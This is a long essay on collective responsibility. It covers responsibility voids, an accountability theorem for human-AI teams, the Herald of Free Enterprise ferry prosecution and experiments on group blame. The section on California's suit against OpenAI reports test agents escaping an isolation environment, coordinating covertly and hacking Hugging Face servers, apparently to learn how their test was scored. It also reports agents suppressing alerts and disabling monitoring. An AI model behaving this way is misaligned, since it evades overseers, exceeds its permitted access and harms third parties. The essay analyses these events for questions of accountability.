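These results describe the worst case. The farm-policy committee can cast its ballots in only 512 ways, and a computer can check them all instantly. Majority votes are easy to check even in a large assembly, because only the totals matter. But even a small group can be hard to check if its members have complicated options. The hardness proof for voids uses just three such people. If each of them makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, there are more than a billion billion combinations.

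Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers cannot rely on trying out mechanisms until one passes. This is consistent with the polynomial-time algorithm, which requires somebody to write out the whole graph first. Their conclusion suggests building accountability into a complicated mechanism from the start, because looking for voids afterwards may be impractical.

A mechanism can pass both checks and still make the wrong person responsible. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind, which was too heavy to stop in time, hit his car and broke his neck, though he recovered. In Jiang and Naumov's table, the vehicles collide if the uncle brakes and not if he drives on, whatever the lorry driver does. The uncle alone is therefore responsible, so there is no void and no diffusion. Most people would want to know why the lorry was following so closely, but the table doesn't include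 the lorry driver's choice of distance.

### A limit on accountability for people and AI systems

The guarantee test concerns what people can prevent. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, start instead from what people can foresee, and they are much more pessimistic. They study teams with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI systems. In one of their examples, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. They want to divide responsibility for each type of outcome into individual shares that satisfy four axioms:

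- **Attributability:** only members who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** no member's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

They measure an AI system's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy among the AI systems in the loop, and let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop.

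Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes, nobody in the loop can have a foresight above 1 − Λ. By the Foreseeability Bound, nobody's share can then exceed 1 − Λ either. Attributability rules out shares for anyone outside the loop, so the total is at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

With four members, the threshold for Λ is 3/4. Suppose each AI system in the loop acts outside its supervisor's approval 90 per cent of the time and has beliefs that are 90 per cent independent. Then Λ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, no share can exceed 0.19, and four shares come to at most 0.76. At least 0.24 of the responsibility therefore belongs to nobody. If Λ were 0.70, the shares could come to as much as 1.20, which is enough to cover all the responsibility.

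Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no amount of auditing, transparency or oversight can restore individual accountability above the threshold, as long as autonomy stays fixed. Their conclusion depends heavily on that condition. A tool that helps a supervisor predict an AI system lowers the system's autonomy by their measure, and so does a veto that keeps its actions within what the supervisor approves. Most of the oversight that could help therefore counts as a reduction in autonomy. The remaining oversight mainly reassigns blame afterwards, so it is not surprising that it fails to restore individual accountability.

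They also ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated teams, which confirmed that the calculations match the theorem. This test doesn't show where real teams fall relative to the threshold, which is about 0.667 for a loop of three. In their hospital example, which uses invented figures, Λ is 0.175, far below that threshold.

### Must the shares add up to one?

The last step of the proof is that *n* numbers each below 1/*n* cannot add up to 1. This step does not use Non-Vacuity. The result therefore depends on the cap on each share and on the fixed total, and there are good reasons to doubt both.

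The argument for the cap seems to rest on a confusion between knowing how an AI system will choose and knowing how likely an outcome is. We can give heads a probability of 1/2 without being able to predict how a fair coin will land. Suppose the only AI system in a loop of four acts entirely on its own, and half of its decisions harm a patient. Λ is then 1, so the cap is 0, but a colleague who knows the system's record can foresee a 1/2 probability of harm. An inequality in Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but their final bound leaves it out. So the theorem at best covers outcomes that are rare to begin with.

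The threshold also depends, strangely, on how many people are in the loop. With Λ at 0.81, a loop of four leaves 0.24 unassigned. If two clerks join just to pass messages along, the six shares of 0.19 can total 1.14, and the deficit disappears even though nobody foresees anything better than before. This is the reverse of the problem of many hands, in which more contributors make it harder to say who is responsible.

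*Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues that outcomes do not come with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. How responsible someone is depends on their own relation to the outcome, not on how responsible anyone else is. For example, if two snipers fire at the same victim, the first does not become half as responsible when we learn about the second.

In defence of Completeness, Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability, a legal rule that makes each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But under that rule the liabilities add up to more than 1, so it is better evidence against a fixed total. The axiom seems to treat blame like compensation, but only compensation has a fixed total, because the victim should not collect the same damages twice.

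Without Completeness, a loop of four with Λ at 0.81 may contain four people or systems who are each responsible to a small degree. If the victims think the harm deserves more responsibility than that, there is a gap in Da Silva's sense, but not a void. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider requiring only a fraction γ of the responsibility to have an owner, which raises the threshold to 1 − γ/*n*, or 7/8 for half the responsibility and four members. They also accept that the theorem does not apply to teams without a feedback loop, and that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the team as a whole caused the outcome.

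Their theorem is also compatible with peer oversight. A pharmacist who has to approve every dose can stop a fatal one without predicting what an AI system will propose. Under the guarantee test, that is enough to make the pharmacist responsible, provided that refusing is safe. If some patients will die without their drugs, the pharmacist cannot prevent every death by refusing everything and has to know which doses are dangerous. Foresight matters in that case, so this part of Tibebu and Shemtaga's worry still applies despite the objections to their theorem.

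### Who loses power when a void closes

Purple closed the void on the three lakes by taking over all the power that mattered. Two-oversight spreads power more widely, because if two agents can each prevent a harm from the start, no agent can force it. This is consistent with Naumov and Tao's theorem that a procedure without voids must be an elected dictatorship, because their theorem requires somebody to be responsible for either outcome, while peer oversight covers only the harmful one.

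The voids now arise when the fish survive rather than when they die, and a void of that kind is hard to object to. Suppose one agent controls the first three of the six factories and spreads their loads evenly. The fish are then safe, but under the guarantee test nobody is responsible for their survival, because nobody could ever have made sure that they died.

Objecting is easier when people disagree about which outcome is the harm. Suppose a state lets either the clemency board or the governor spare a prisoner without the other's consent. Both are responsible for every execution of an innocent person. But suppose the two decide at the same time, and the board spares a guilty prisoner in return for a bribe. Under the guarantee test, the board is not responsible for that decision, because the governor might have spared the prisoner anyway. States require two signatures partly to prevent such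 bargains.

A designer cannot avoid this by granting more vetoes. If one person can guarantee that a prisoner lives, nobody else can guarantee that the prisoner dies. Before dividing up control, somebody has to decide whether a wrongful execution or a corrupt pardon is the worse mistake.

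## The Herald of Free Enterprise, and blaming an organisation

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. It capsized four minutes after passing the outer harbour wall. The accident killed 193 people, according to the British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. Pettit uses the case in *Responsibility Incorporated* to argue that blaming individuals can leave part of a wrong that nobody answers for, and that the company should answer for that part.

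*Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), by the Law Commission, which proposes law reforms for England and Wales, recounts the findings of the official inquiry led by a judge, Mr Justice Sheen. The assistant bosun, a junior member of the deck crew, was supposed to close the doors, but he was asleep in his cabin and missed the call to stations. The chief officer had a duty to make sure that the doors were closed, but he took this to mean checking that the assistant bosun was at the controls. Waiting to see the doors close would have taken less than three minutes, but loading officers never did so because they always felt under pressure to leave the berth at once.

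The master in command followed a system that the company's senior master had approved. The ship's standing orders contained nothing about closing the doors, and they required the master to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless he had heard of a problem. So when the assistant bosun was absent, no report reached the bridge, and the master took that to mean that all was well.

Other company ships had already sailed with open doors, and managers had not acted on the reports. The inquiry also found that in 1985 the master of a sister ship had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Managers ashore dismissed the idea, and one jokingly asked whether the officers also needed a light to show that the crewman was awake and sober.

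Sheen called the chief officer's failure the most immediate of the many faults, but found the underlying faults higher up in the company. The directors had not asked themselves what orders the safety of their ships required. He said that "from top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness", and that everyone in management, from the board down to the junior superintendents, shared responsibility.

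### Why the prosecution failed

In June 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. The trial collapsed in October 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the judge found too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, including the captain. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

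The case against the company failed because of a rule called the identification doctrine. A company has no mind of its own, so the court looked for a person senior enough to count as its "directing mind". The company could be guilty of manslaughter only if such a person was guilty of it. The judge also refused to let prosecutors combine the smaller faults of several people into one large fault, which lawyers call aggregation.

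The case against the senior individuals failed on the evidence. Prosecutors had to show that a reasonably prudent person in each defendant's position would have seen an obvious and serious risk of the ship sailing with its doors open. Masters who worked for the company testified that the risk had not occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described their own ships' precautions but did not say that the Herald's system was obviously dangerous. The Law Commission thought that this evidence would have been a problem for the prosecution even if the court had allowed aggregation, since it suggested that the company's attitude was not unique in the industry.

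The identification doctrine favours large companies, because the people who make the fatal mistakes there rarely run the firm. By 1996, English prosecutors had only ever brought four manslaughter cases against companies. The only conviction was of a one-man company, whose managing director was plainly its directing mind.

Courts applied the doctrine again after a 1997 rail crash at Southall in west London, where a high-speed train passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven passengers. Two devices that could have stopped the train were switched off, and the driver was alone in the cab. In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the Court of Appeal confirmed that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence unless an identified individual was also guilty. It also rejected aggregation and left any reform to Parliament.

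Seven years later, Parliament passed the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. The Act's *Explanatory Notes* confirm that the offence no longer depends on the guilt of any individual. The penalty is a fine, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* guidance.

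The Act still requires that the way senior management ran the organisation's activities be "a substantial element" in the breach. Prosecutors therefore don't have to find one guilty director, but they must trace much of the failure to senior management. Sheen's findings about the board would have helped them do that. The Law Commission had proposed a similar offence without the condition about senior management, and thought a jury could probably have convicted the ferry company of that offence.

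A newer reform would have made less difference. Irwin Mitchell's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), a law firm's note on the Crime and Policing Act 2026, explains that since 29 June 2026 companies have been liable for any offence a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority. The old doctrine survives alongside this rule, according to another firm's note, Dechert's *Beyond the Directing Mind*. Both routes need a guilty individual, and the ferry prosecutors could not find one among the senior defendants.

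### The company as a group agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), Pettit and Christian List think the law had targeted the wrong defendant. A group agent is an organisation that forms judgements and aims through its own procedures and acts on them. Its judgements and aims can differ from those of its members, and Pettit's voting argument was meant to show by how much. If the members have excuses that the organisation lacks, such as ignorance or pressure from above, their combined responsibility can fall short of what the wrong deserves.

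Not every group can take up the remainder. Pettit sets three conditions for holding any agent responsible, whether a person or an organisation:

- The agent faces a choice between options that differ in value, so that it can do something good or bad.
- It can understand the options and get the evidence it needs to judge them.
- It has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgement.

A crowd leaving a stadium fails the second condition, because it has no procedure for reaching a judgement. The ferry company seems to meet the first and third, since it could decide how its ships prepared for sea and could have paid for a light. The second is less clear, because Sheen found that the directors never considered the question. But the condition concerns what an agent is able to judge, and a driver who never thinks about the brakes is still responsible for having them checked. The company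 had a board, received reports from its masters and answered them, so it could have considered the danger.

The third condition raises a puzzle, because a company acts only through people. If the chief officer controlled whether he stayed on the car deck, it may seem that nothing was left for the company to control. Pettit answers by comparing the company to boiling water in a sealed flask. One particular molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company can arrange its work so that somebody will probably leave the doors open, while the person who does so still controls his own act. On this account, the company's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility without reducing it.

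The argument from incentives is more practical. If only individuals can be at fault, people have a reason to organise their work so that no individual is seriously at fault, and then enjoy the profits. The Herald Families Association, which represented relatives of the dead, told the Law Commission that under the identification doctrine a board could protect itself by giving none of its members responsibility for safety. No single person had been in charge of safety at the ferry company. The Commission also cites research on drug companies that contracted out their safety tests so that the laboratories would bear the responsibility if price competition lowered the quality of the checks.

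Pettit adds that blame can help a group meet the conditions for responsibility when it does not yet fully meet them, much as parents hold children responsible to make them responsible. A company that expects to be blamed for unsafe ships has a reason to create the committee or reporting line it lacks.

These are good reasons to penalise the organisation, but weaker reasons to think it morally responsible, because a tax on accidents would also give the board a reason to make sure the doors are shut. And directors who deliberately put nobody in charge of safety are already individually responsible for that decision.

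### The case against blaming the company

John Hasnas, an American legal scholar, calls the responsibility deficit a "phantom menace". If investigators have given every person at the company the blame that their own conduct deserves, an individualist can say that no blame is left to assign. On this view, any harm which that blame doesn't account for is misfortune, which may justify compensation but not blaming another party. Szigeti says much the same about committees whose members all did their part properly.

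In a 2012 article, Hasnas also proposes skipping the question of whether companies are moral agents and asking what calling them responsible would achieve. Victims can already sue a company for compensation, and regulators can already make it change its methods, without anyone deciding that it is morally to blame. In Hasnas's view, blame adds permission to punish. But a company can't go to prison, and a fine falls on its shareholders, employees and customers, most of whom had nothing to do with the wrong.

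The Law Commission considered this objection and gave two answers. The first was that shareholders accept a company's losses along with its profits, and a fine is one more loss. The second was that punishing an individual also hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as the prisoner's children. The first answer is reasonable for investors but doesn't cover a deckhand who loses a job. The second overlooks that the prisoner suffers too, whereas when a company pays a fine, it may be that nobody who did wrong suffers.

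Disaster Action, another group of bereaved families, had a better idea. It agreed that courts should be able to fine companies, but warned of "overspill" on to workers and consumers, and argued that a company can be rehabilitated in ways a person cannot. In response, the Commission changed its mind and recommended that courts be able to order a convicted company to correct the failure that led to the death. Hasnas could accept such orders as regulation. The disagreement is then about whether a court should condemn the company before ordering it to change.

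The Southall case shows that little may depend on this. The train operator was not convicted of manslaughter, but it pleaded guilty to a safety offence, and the judge fined it £1.5 million for what he described as a serious fault of senior management. A manslaughter conviction would also have led to a fine. Counsel for the Attorney General told the Court of Appeal that the public interest required the "more emphatic denunciation" that such a conviction carries. If Hasnas is right, a manslaughter conviction would have added only that denunciation.

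Convicting a company of unlawful killing may still be worth something to the victims' relatives, because a conviction for breaking a safety regulation doesn't describe what they think happened. That is a reason to want an accurate verdict on the company's conduct, but it doesn't show that the company has a share of moral responsibility left over after everyone inside it has been judged.

Another individualist, the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez, worries that people who have blamed a company will stop looking for the individuals responsible. The old doctrine at least forced prosecutors to look, because they could not convict the company otherwise. Since the 2007 Act came into force in April 2008, they have been able to convict a company without identifying a guilty individual. The Law Commission meant the corporate offence to exist alongside individual offences, but prosecutors with limited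 time may well settle for the easier conviction.

### Was there a void?

There was no responsibility void on the Herald. Each of three people could have kept the ship from sailing with its doors open: the assistant bosun by closing them, the chief officer by waiting until they were closed, and the master by refusing to leave until somebody confirmed they were closed. All three are therefore responsible under the guarantee test, although the case against the assistant bosun rests on what he did before he fell asleep, because he had no options while sleeping. The case is an example of diffusion, like that of the two factories on the river.

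The guarantee test clears the managers who refused the light. They could not be sure that a light would save the ship, because a master might have failed to look at it. This reverses the inquiry's emphasis on the people higher up, which is another reason not to use the test to assign blame. Under the dominance test the managers are responsible, since fitting a light could prevent a disaster and was very unlikely to cause one. They are also responsible under the probability test if the master would have noticed a warning, because the missing light was then one of the causes of the deaths.

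Responsibility was also fragmented. The crew on duty were responsible for that day's departure with open doors, but not for the company's practice, over several years, of sending ships to sea without a reliable check that the doors were shut. The managers and directors were responsible for the lack of a check, though none of them made any decisions on the quay at Zeebrugge. An account that names only the sleeping crewman leaves out the lack of a check, which was the failure most likely to happen again.

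So when people say that nobody answered for the Herald, they may mean any of several things.

| Kind of gap | What is missing | Did it occur? |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsibility void** | any responsible individual | no |
| **Failure of proof** | evidence good enough for a criminal court | yes, for the senior defendants |
| **Failure of legal doctrine** | a rule that lets a court judge how the company was run | yes, until April 2008 |
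| **Shortfall** | enough individual blame to match the harm | arguably |

The case involved failures of both proof and doctrine, and one could have occurred without the other. A better rule would have let the jury consider the company's whole system, but jurors would still have heard experienced masters say that they had seen no danger in it. Neither failure explains why the chief officer and the assistant bosun went free. The judge had not ruled out convicting them, but prosecutors chose not to continue without the other defendants.

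Criminal law also requires more than the three tests do. A manager who ignored a sensible request for a light may be responsible for the deaths without being reckless enough for manslaughter. The acquittals therefore do not show that the senior defendants were blameless, and the judge may have been right even if Sheen's criticism of management was fair.

Pettit's argument depends on this shortfall, but the ferry is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Falling asleep is a small fault compared with 193 deaths. The mismatch would be just as great if a lone lorry driver dozed off, ran on to a railway line and derailed a full train, yet there would be no organisation to blame for the difference. Small lapses sometimes have enormous consequences, however many people are involved. To show that a group agent must answer for the remainder, Pettit would need a case in which the members' faults are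 too small to account for the organisation's fault, not merely small compared with the harm.

Perhaps the sloppiness that Sheen described was such a fault. It lasted while crews changed, and no single director created it. But Sheen found that the managers had not done their jobs, and several of them had received warnings. Once each manager has been blamed for that, it is hard to say how much blame is left for the organisation.

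The company was still a sensible target. It could change the standing orders for every ship at once, and it would still exist after the managers of 1987 had retired. One can accept this and also agree with Hasnas about the deficit.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026 targets the organisation from the start. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

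California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state calls this a public nuisance. It wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. According to the complaint, quoted by Bonk (2026) in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, OpenAI made its agents without the safeguards and monitoring "necessary to adequately protect" users.

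The three tests assume agency, and it is disputed whether AI agents have the kind that responsibility requires. If they don't, the attack had no responsible participants, and it isn't the extreme case of many hands that seven hundred participants make it look like. The question is then whether the people who built the test environment, decided how closely to monitor it and let the agents run are responsible. Their position is roughly that of the ferry's managers. If stronger isolation or monitoring was available and could only have made a break-in less likely, whoever decided against it is responsible under the dominance test, however many agents took part.

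Unlike the ferry prosecution, the state's case is civil, so it doesn't depend on convicting an employee first. It depends on what the company should have expected. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in light of OpenAI's poor security practices. If that is right, nobody who knew about those practices can plead ignorance, and there is no epistemic void.

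OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

Common practice in their trade also supported the ferry's masters. The Law Commission would have let a jury consider such practice without treating it as conclusive, since a whole industry can fall far below a reasonable standard. OpenAI's version of the defence has a further problem, because if the labs had identified the danger before July, that supports the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable.

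## Experiments on how people act and assign blame in groups

The three tests often disagree, and so far the main way to choose between them has been to ask whether their results seem fair. Experiments can show how other people judge similar cases. Braham and van Hees intend avoidance potential to make precise the familiar idea that holding someone responsible implies we could reasonably have demanded that they act otherwise. If they are right, the probability test should fit people's judgements fairly well.

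### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to let mice be gassed. In one version, 124 people each decided the fate of a single mouse. In the other, 128 people in groups of eight chose at the same time, and eight mice died if even one member took the money. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.

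Of those who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. Every mouse in the group condition died. Group members were much more likely to take the money if they doubted that all seven others would refuse it.

In the group version, as with the clemency petition, nobody can save the mice alone. Under the guarantee test, people who decide alone are therefore responsible for a death, but group members are not. Under the dominance and probability tests, anyone who takes the money is responsible in both versions, whatever they expect of the others.

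If people excused themselves by the guarantee test, we would expect this difference between the two versions. But beliefs play no part in that test, so it can't explain why group members who expected to be decisive took the money less often. They seem to have responded to the chance that refusing would save the mice, which none of the three tests measures.

They may also have taken the money while considering themselves responsible. A person deciding alone could save one mouse for certain by giving up €10. The median group member put the chance that all the others would refuse at 10 per cent, so giving up €10 would save only 0.8 of a mouse on average. Falk and colleagues allow that some may have found the price too high. About 18 per cent of those who were sure that refusing would make no difference still refused.

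A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Among people who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10 for themselves instead. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled everybody's donation, 58.3 per cent kept the money. Group members greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome, which was about 0.2 per cent. When they learned that their group's donation was lost and chose again, the selfish share rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people who decided alone.

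Other groups chose in turn, and each member knew the earlier choices. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, only 8 of the 153 people who chose later gave up the money. Under the guarantee and dominance tests, the rest were not responsible for the loss, because they could not restore the donation.

### Punishing voters one at a time

In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (2014), Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy measured blame by letting people punish the voters who had harmed them. They put 144 students in groups of six, each with three voters and three receivers. The voters chose in turn, by majority, between 5 points for everyone and an unequal split that gave each voter 9 points and each receiver 1. A receiver could then give up one point to take up to seven from the voters. The receivers said in advance what they would do after every possible sequence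 of votes.

The table gives the average number of points each voter lost when the unequal split won.

| Votes, in order | First voter | Second voter | Third voter | Responsible under the guarantee test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unequal, unequal, unequal** | 1.50 | 1.85 | 0.86 | nobody |
| **Unequal, unequal, equal** | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.26 | nobody |
| **Unequal, equal, unequal** | 1.68 | 0.07 | 2.39 | third voter |
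| **Equal, unequal, unequal** | 0.11 | 1.83 | 2.33 | second and third voters |

In the first two rows, the outcome is a responsibility void under the guarantee test, because neither of the first two voters could have blocked the unequal split alone. Yet the voters lost about the same total in every row, between 4.04 and 4.27 points, so the receivers did not see a void in those two cases.

Under the dominance test, everyone who voted for the unequal split while the result was still open is responsible. Under the probability test, the third voter in the first row is also responsible, because the third vote and either of the other two were enough for a majority. This voter lost 0.86 points, less than the other two but well above the average loss of 0.15 for people who voted for the equal split.

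The receivers seem to have punished the selfish vote itself, not its part in the outcome. A third voter who chose the unequal split after the *equal* one had already won lost almost the same amount, 0.92 points, even though that vote contributed to no harm. The dominance test fits this better than the probability test, which the previous result alone appears to partly support.

The main finding is that the decisive voter, the second to choose the unequal split, lost the most points. None of the tests predicts this. Decisive voters lost 2.12 points on average, compared with 1.72 for others who chose the unequal split while the result was open. Within individual rows, the difference is statistically significant only in the last two, where the decisive voter voted last.

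Some voters seem to have anticipated this. Of the 43 who always chose the unequal split when they voted third and had the deciding vote, 9 chose the equal split when they voted second and the first voter had chosen the unequal one. That left the decision, and most of the blame, with the third voter. Second voters in that position averaged 7.75 points if they voted for the equal split and 7.10 if they didn't.

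Casting the decisive vote mattered less in later experiments. In *Blame and praise*, Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues (2025) used groups with five voters. The decisive voter for an unfair split lost 1.52 points, compared with 1.18 and 0.99 for the two who had already voted for it. The difference disappeared when recipients could reward voters as well as punish them, and how someone voted always explained more than whether the vote was decisive.

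*An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making* (Kraus, 2023) did not replicate the extra punishment for decisive voters. It was not an exact replication, because Kraus changed how people became voters and preselected one of the options. Punishment again depended on how unkind the vote was.

### Blame within a team

Punishment can express anger at a selfish person as well as a judgement about who caused what. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) removed selfishness by asking people to assign blame to team members who had only failed at a task. In their first experiment, 83 students read about a team of four chefs on a cooking show, who would win if the main course, the dessert and at least one of two starters succeeded. A second experiment, with 61 students, used a computer game with the same structure.

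The two starter chefs are A and B, and the other two are C and D. To apply the three tests, we have to treat success as an option each chef had. Nobody could then guarantee a win, so nobody is ever responsible for a loss under the guarantee test. Succeeding is always at least as good for the team as failing, so everyone who fails is responsible under the dominance test. Under the probability test, A can be responsible for a loss only if B also fails, because if B succeeds, the team has a good starter and A's failure isn't a cause of the loss.

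| Result in the second experiment | Average blame for A, from 0 to 10 | A under the probability test |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone fails** | 5.75 | responsible |
| **Only B succeeds** | 3.69 | not responsible |
| **Only C succeeds** | 6.00 | responsible |
| **C and D succeed** | 6.95 | responsible |

The probability test correctly predicts that A's blame falls when B succeeds, and that it does not change when only C succeeds (the difference between 5.75 and 6.00 is not significant). But people still blamed A quite a lot in the second row, for a loss that A's failure did not cause. They also blamed A more in the last row, where the team would have won if A had succeeded.

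Zultan and colleagues explain blame by how close a person came to being decisive. Their model measures closeness by how many teammates' results would have to change before this person's success would have won the game, and it assigns extra blame if several different sets of changes would be enough. The model explains the last row, but wrongly predicts more blame for A when only C succeeds.

The probability test does better if the difference between two avoidance potentials counts as a degree of responsibility, as with Ruth and Paul. In a third experiment, with 40 people, a team could win only if D succeeded and either C or both A and B also succeeded. If each player treats the others' results as coin tosses, D's failure is certain to be a cause of a loss, C's has a 3/4 chance of being one, and A's and B's each have a 1/2 chance. When all four failed, the average blame on a scale from 0 to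 20 was 19.25 for D, 15.35 for C, and about 13 for A and B.

Zultan and colleagues' model gives the same order. The two accounts differ in what people have to imagine, since the model starts from what the teammates actually did and the probability test from what a player could have expected. These experiments can't show which account is right, because the experimenters deliberately left out the players' beliefs.

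### Handing over an unfair choice

In the voting experiment, some people avoided blame by leaving the decision to someone else. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) had earlier studied this more directly. In groups of four, the first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, choose an unfair split that gave the first two players 9 points each and the two receivers 1 each, or let the second player decide. In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a die instead. A receiver could again pay one point to take away up to seven.

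| How the unfair split came about | First player lost | Second player lost |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chose it** | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| **First player delegated, second player chose it** | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| **First player delegated, die chose it** | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A first player who delegates could have guaranteed a fair split, like the university dean who leaves a proposal to a committee. Under all three tests, the first player is therefore responsible in every row. The second player is also responsible in the middle row.

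The receivers still punished delegators to some extent. A first player who delegated lost 1.31 points if the second player chose the unfair split, but only 0.24 if the second player chose fairly. The 1.31 points is less than a third of what first players lost for choosing the unfair split themselves. This doesn't contradict the tests, which determine who is responsible, not how much punishment they deserve.

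Avoidance potential can account for some of the reduction. Of the second players who got to decide, 40 per cent chose the unfair split, so delegating was much less likely to lead to an unfair split than choosing one directly. But Bartling and Fischbacher gave the die the same 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair split, and people who delegated to it lost more than twice as much as those who delegated to a person, so a human delegate seems to take over blame in a way that a die cannot.

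The first two players together lost 5.27 points to punishment when a person made the unfair choice and 3.66 when the die did, even though a person had decided to roll it. These totals do not support the idea that people divide a fixed amount of blame among whoever can bear it.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a different measure, which divides responsibility according to how much each person's act raised the chance of the unfair split. Given the choices people made, that chance was about 39 per cent at the start and 40 per cent after the first player delegated. The measure would so assign the delegator only about 2 per cent of the responsibility, but about a quarter of the punishment that receivers gave the two players went to the delegator. Perhaps the receivers expected second players to choose the unfair split more often than they did. Bartling and Fischbacher found that their measure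 predicted punishment better than theories based on outcomes or intentions, but in Bhatia and colleagues' larger groups it did no better than simpler rules.

When first players knew that receivers could punish them, 56 per cent delegated the choice, compared with 17 per cent when there was no punishment. Delegating was the most profitable option when punishment was possible, which is a good reason not to let a procedure's designers rely on the public to blame the right person.

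### Teammates that are AI systems

An AI system could absorb blame, as the second player did, or leave most of it with the human, as the die did. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that it leaves more with the human. In four studies with 1,801 participants, people read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. They assigned the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. Even people who imagined being that human member did so.

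Participants saw the AI system as less autonomous, and this helped explain the result statistically. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their analysis plans in advance, and nobody in the studies had anything to lose, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The result is consistent with people using the same standard for humans who work with AI as for humans who work with other humans. The scenarios did not specify who could have stopped the mistake. If readers assumed that an employee can overrule an AI system but not a colleague, they were imagining two different mechanisms. The employee would have had a dependable veto only when working with the AI system, and so would be responsible under the guarantee test only in that case.

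People can put more of the blame on an AI system when a scenario specifies who did what. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes hacking cases in which a human and an AI system both played a part. With a medium level of human involvement, participants put more blame on whichever of the two carried out the hack. This resembles the delegation experiment, where the person who made the final choice lost the most.

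The wider evidence on how people blame machines is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors allocate fault when an AI system can and cannot receive a share. It cites one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more. Whether advice comes from a human or an AI seems to matter less. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), 633 people rated advisers whose selfish advice someone had followed, and human advisers scored only about two points higher than AI advisers.

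### Could an experiment find a void?

Falk and colleagues observed what people did for money, not whether they felt responsible. Bartling and his co-authors observed punishment, which costs the punisher something, and people may also punish to reduce inequality or satisfy anger. In the experiment on advice, 155 of the 633 participants never paid to punish anyone, but they still rated how responsible people were. So even when nobody punishes an outcome, people may still think someone is responsible for it.

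People's feelings about their own part in an outcome are also a poor guide to who is responsible. In a game in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), human players claimed more credit for successes shared with a partner than blame for shared failures. AI agents showed less of this bias. If every member of a group plays down their own part in a failure, they may all feel that nobody is responsible when several of them are.

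Ordinary people also don't share one standard to compare the tests with. Bhatia and colleagues found three main types of people: those who hardly punished or rewarded anyone, those who concentrated on the decisive voter, and those who looked mostly at how each person had voted. An average can hide these disagreements. In these data, the guarantee test describes blame poorly, the dominance test fits the voting results fairly well, and the probability test better explains blame within teams.

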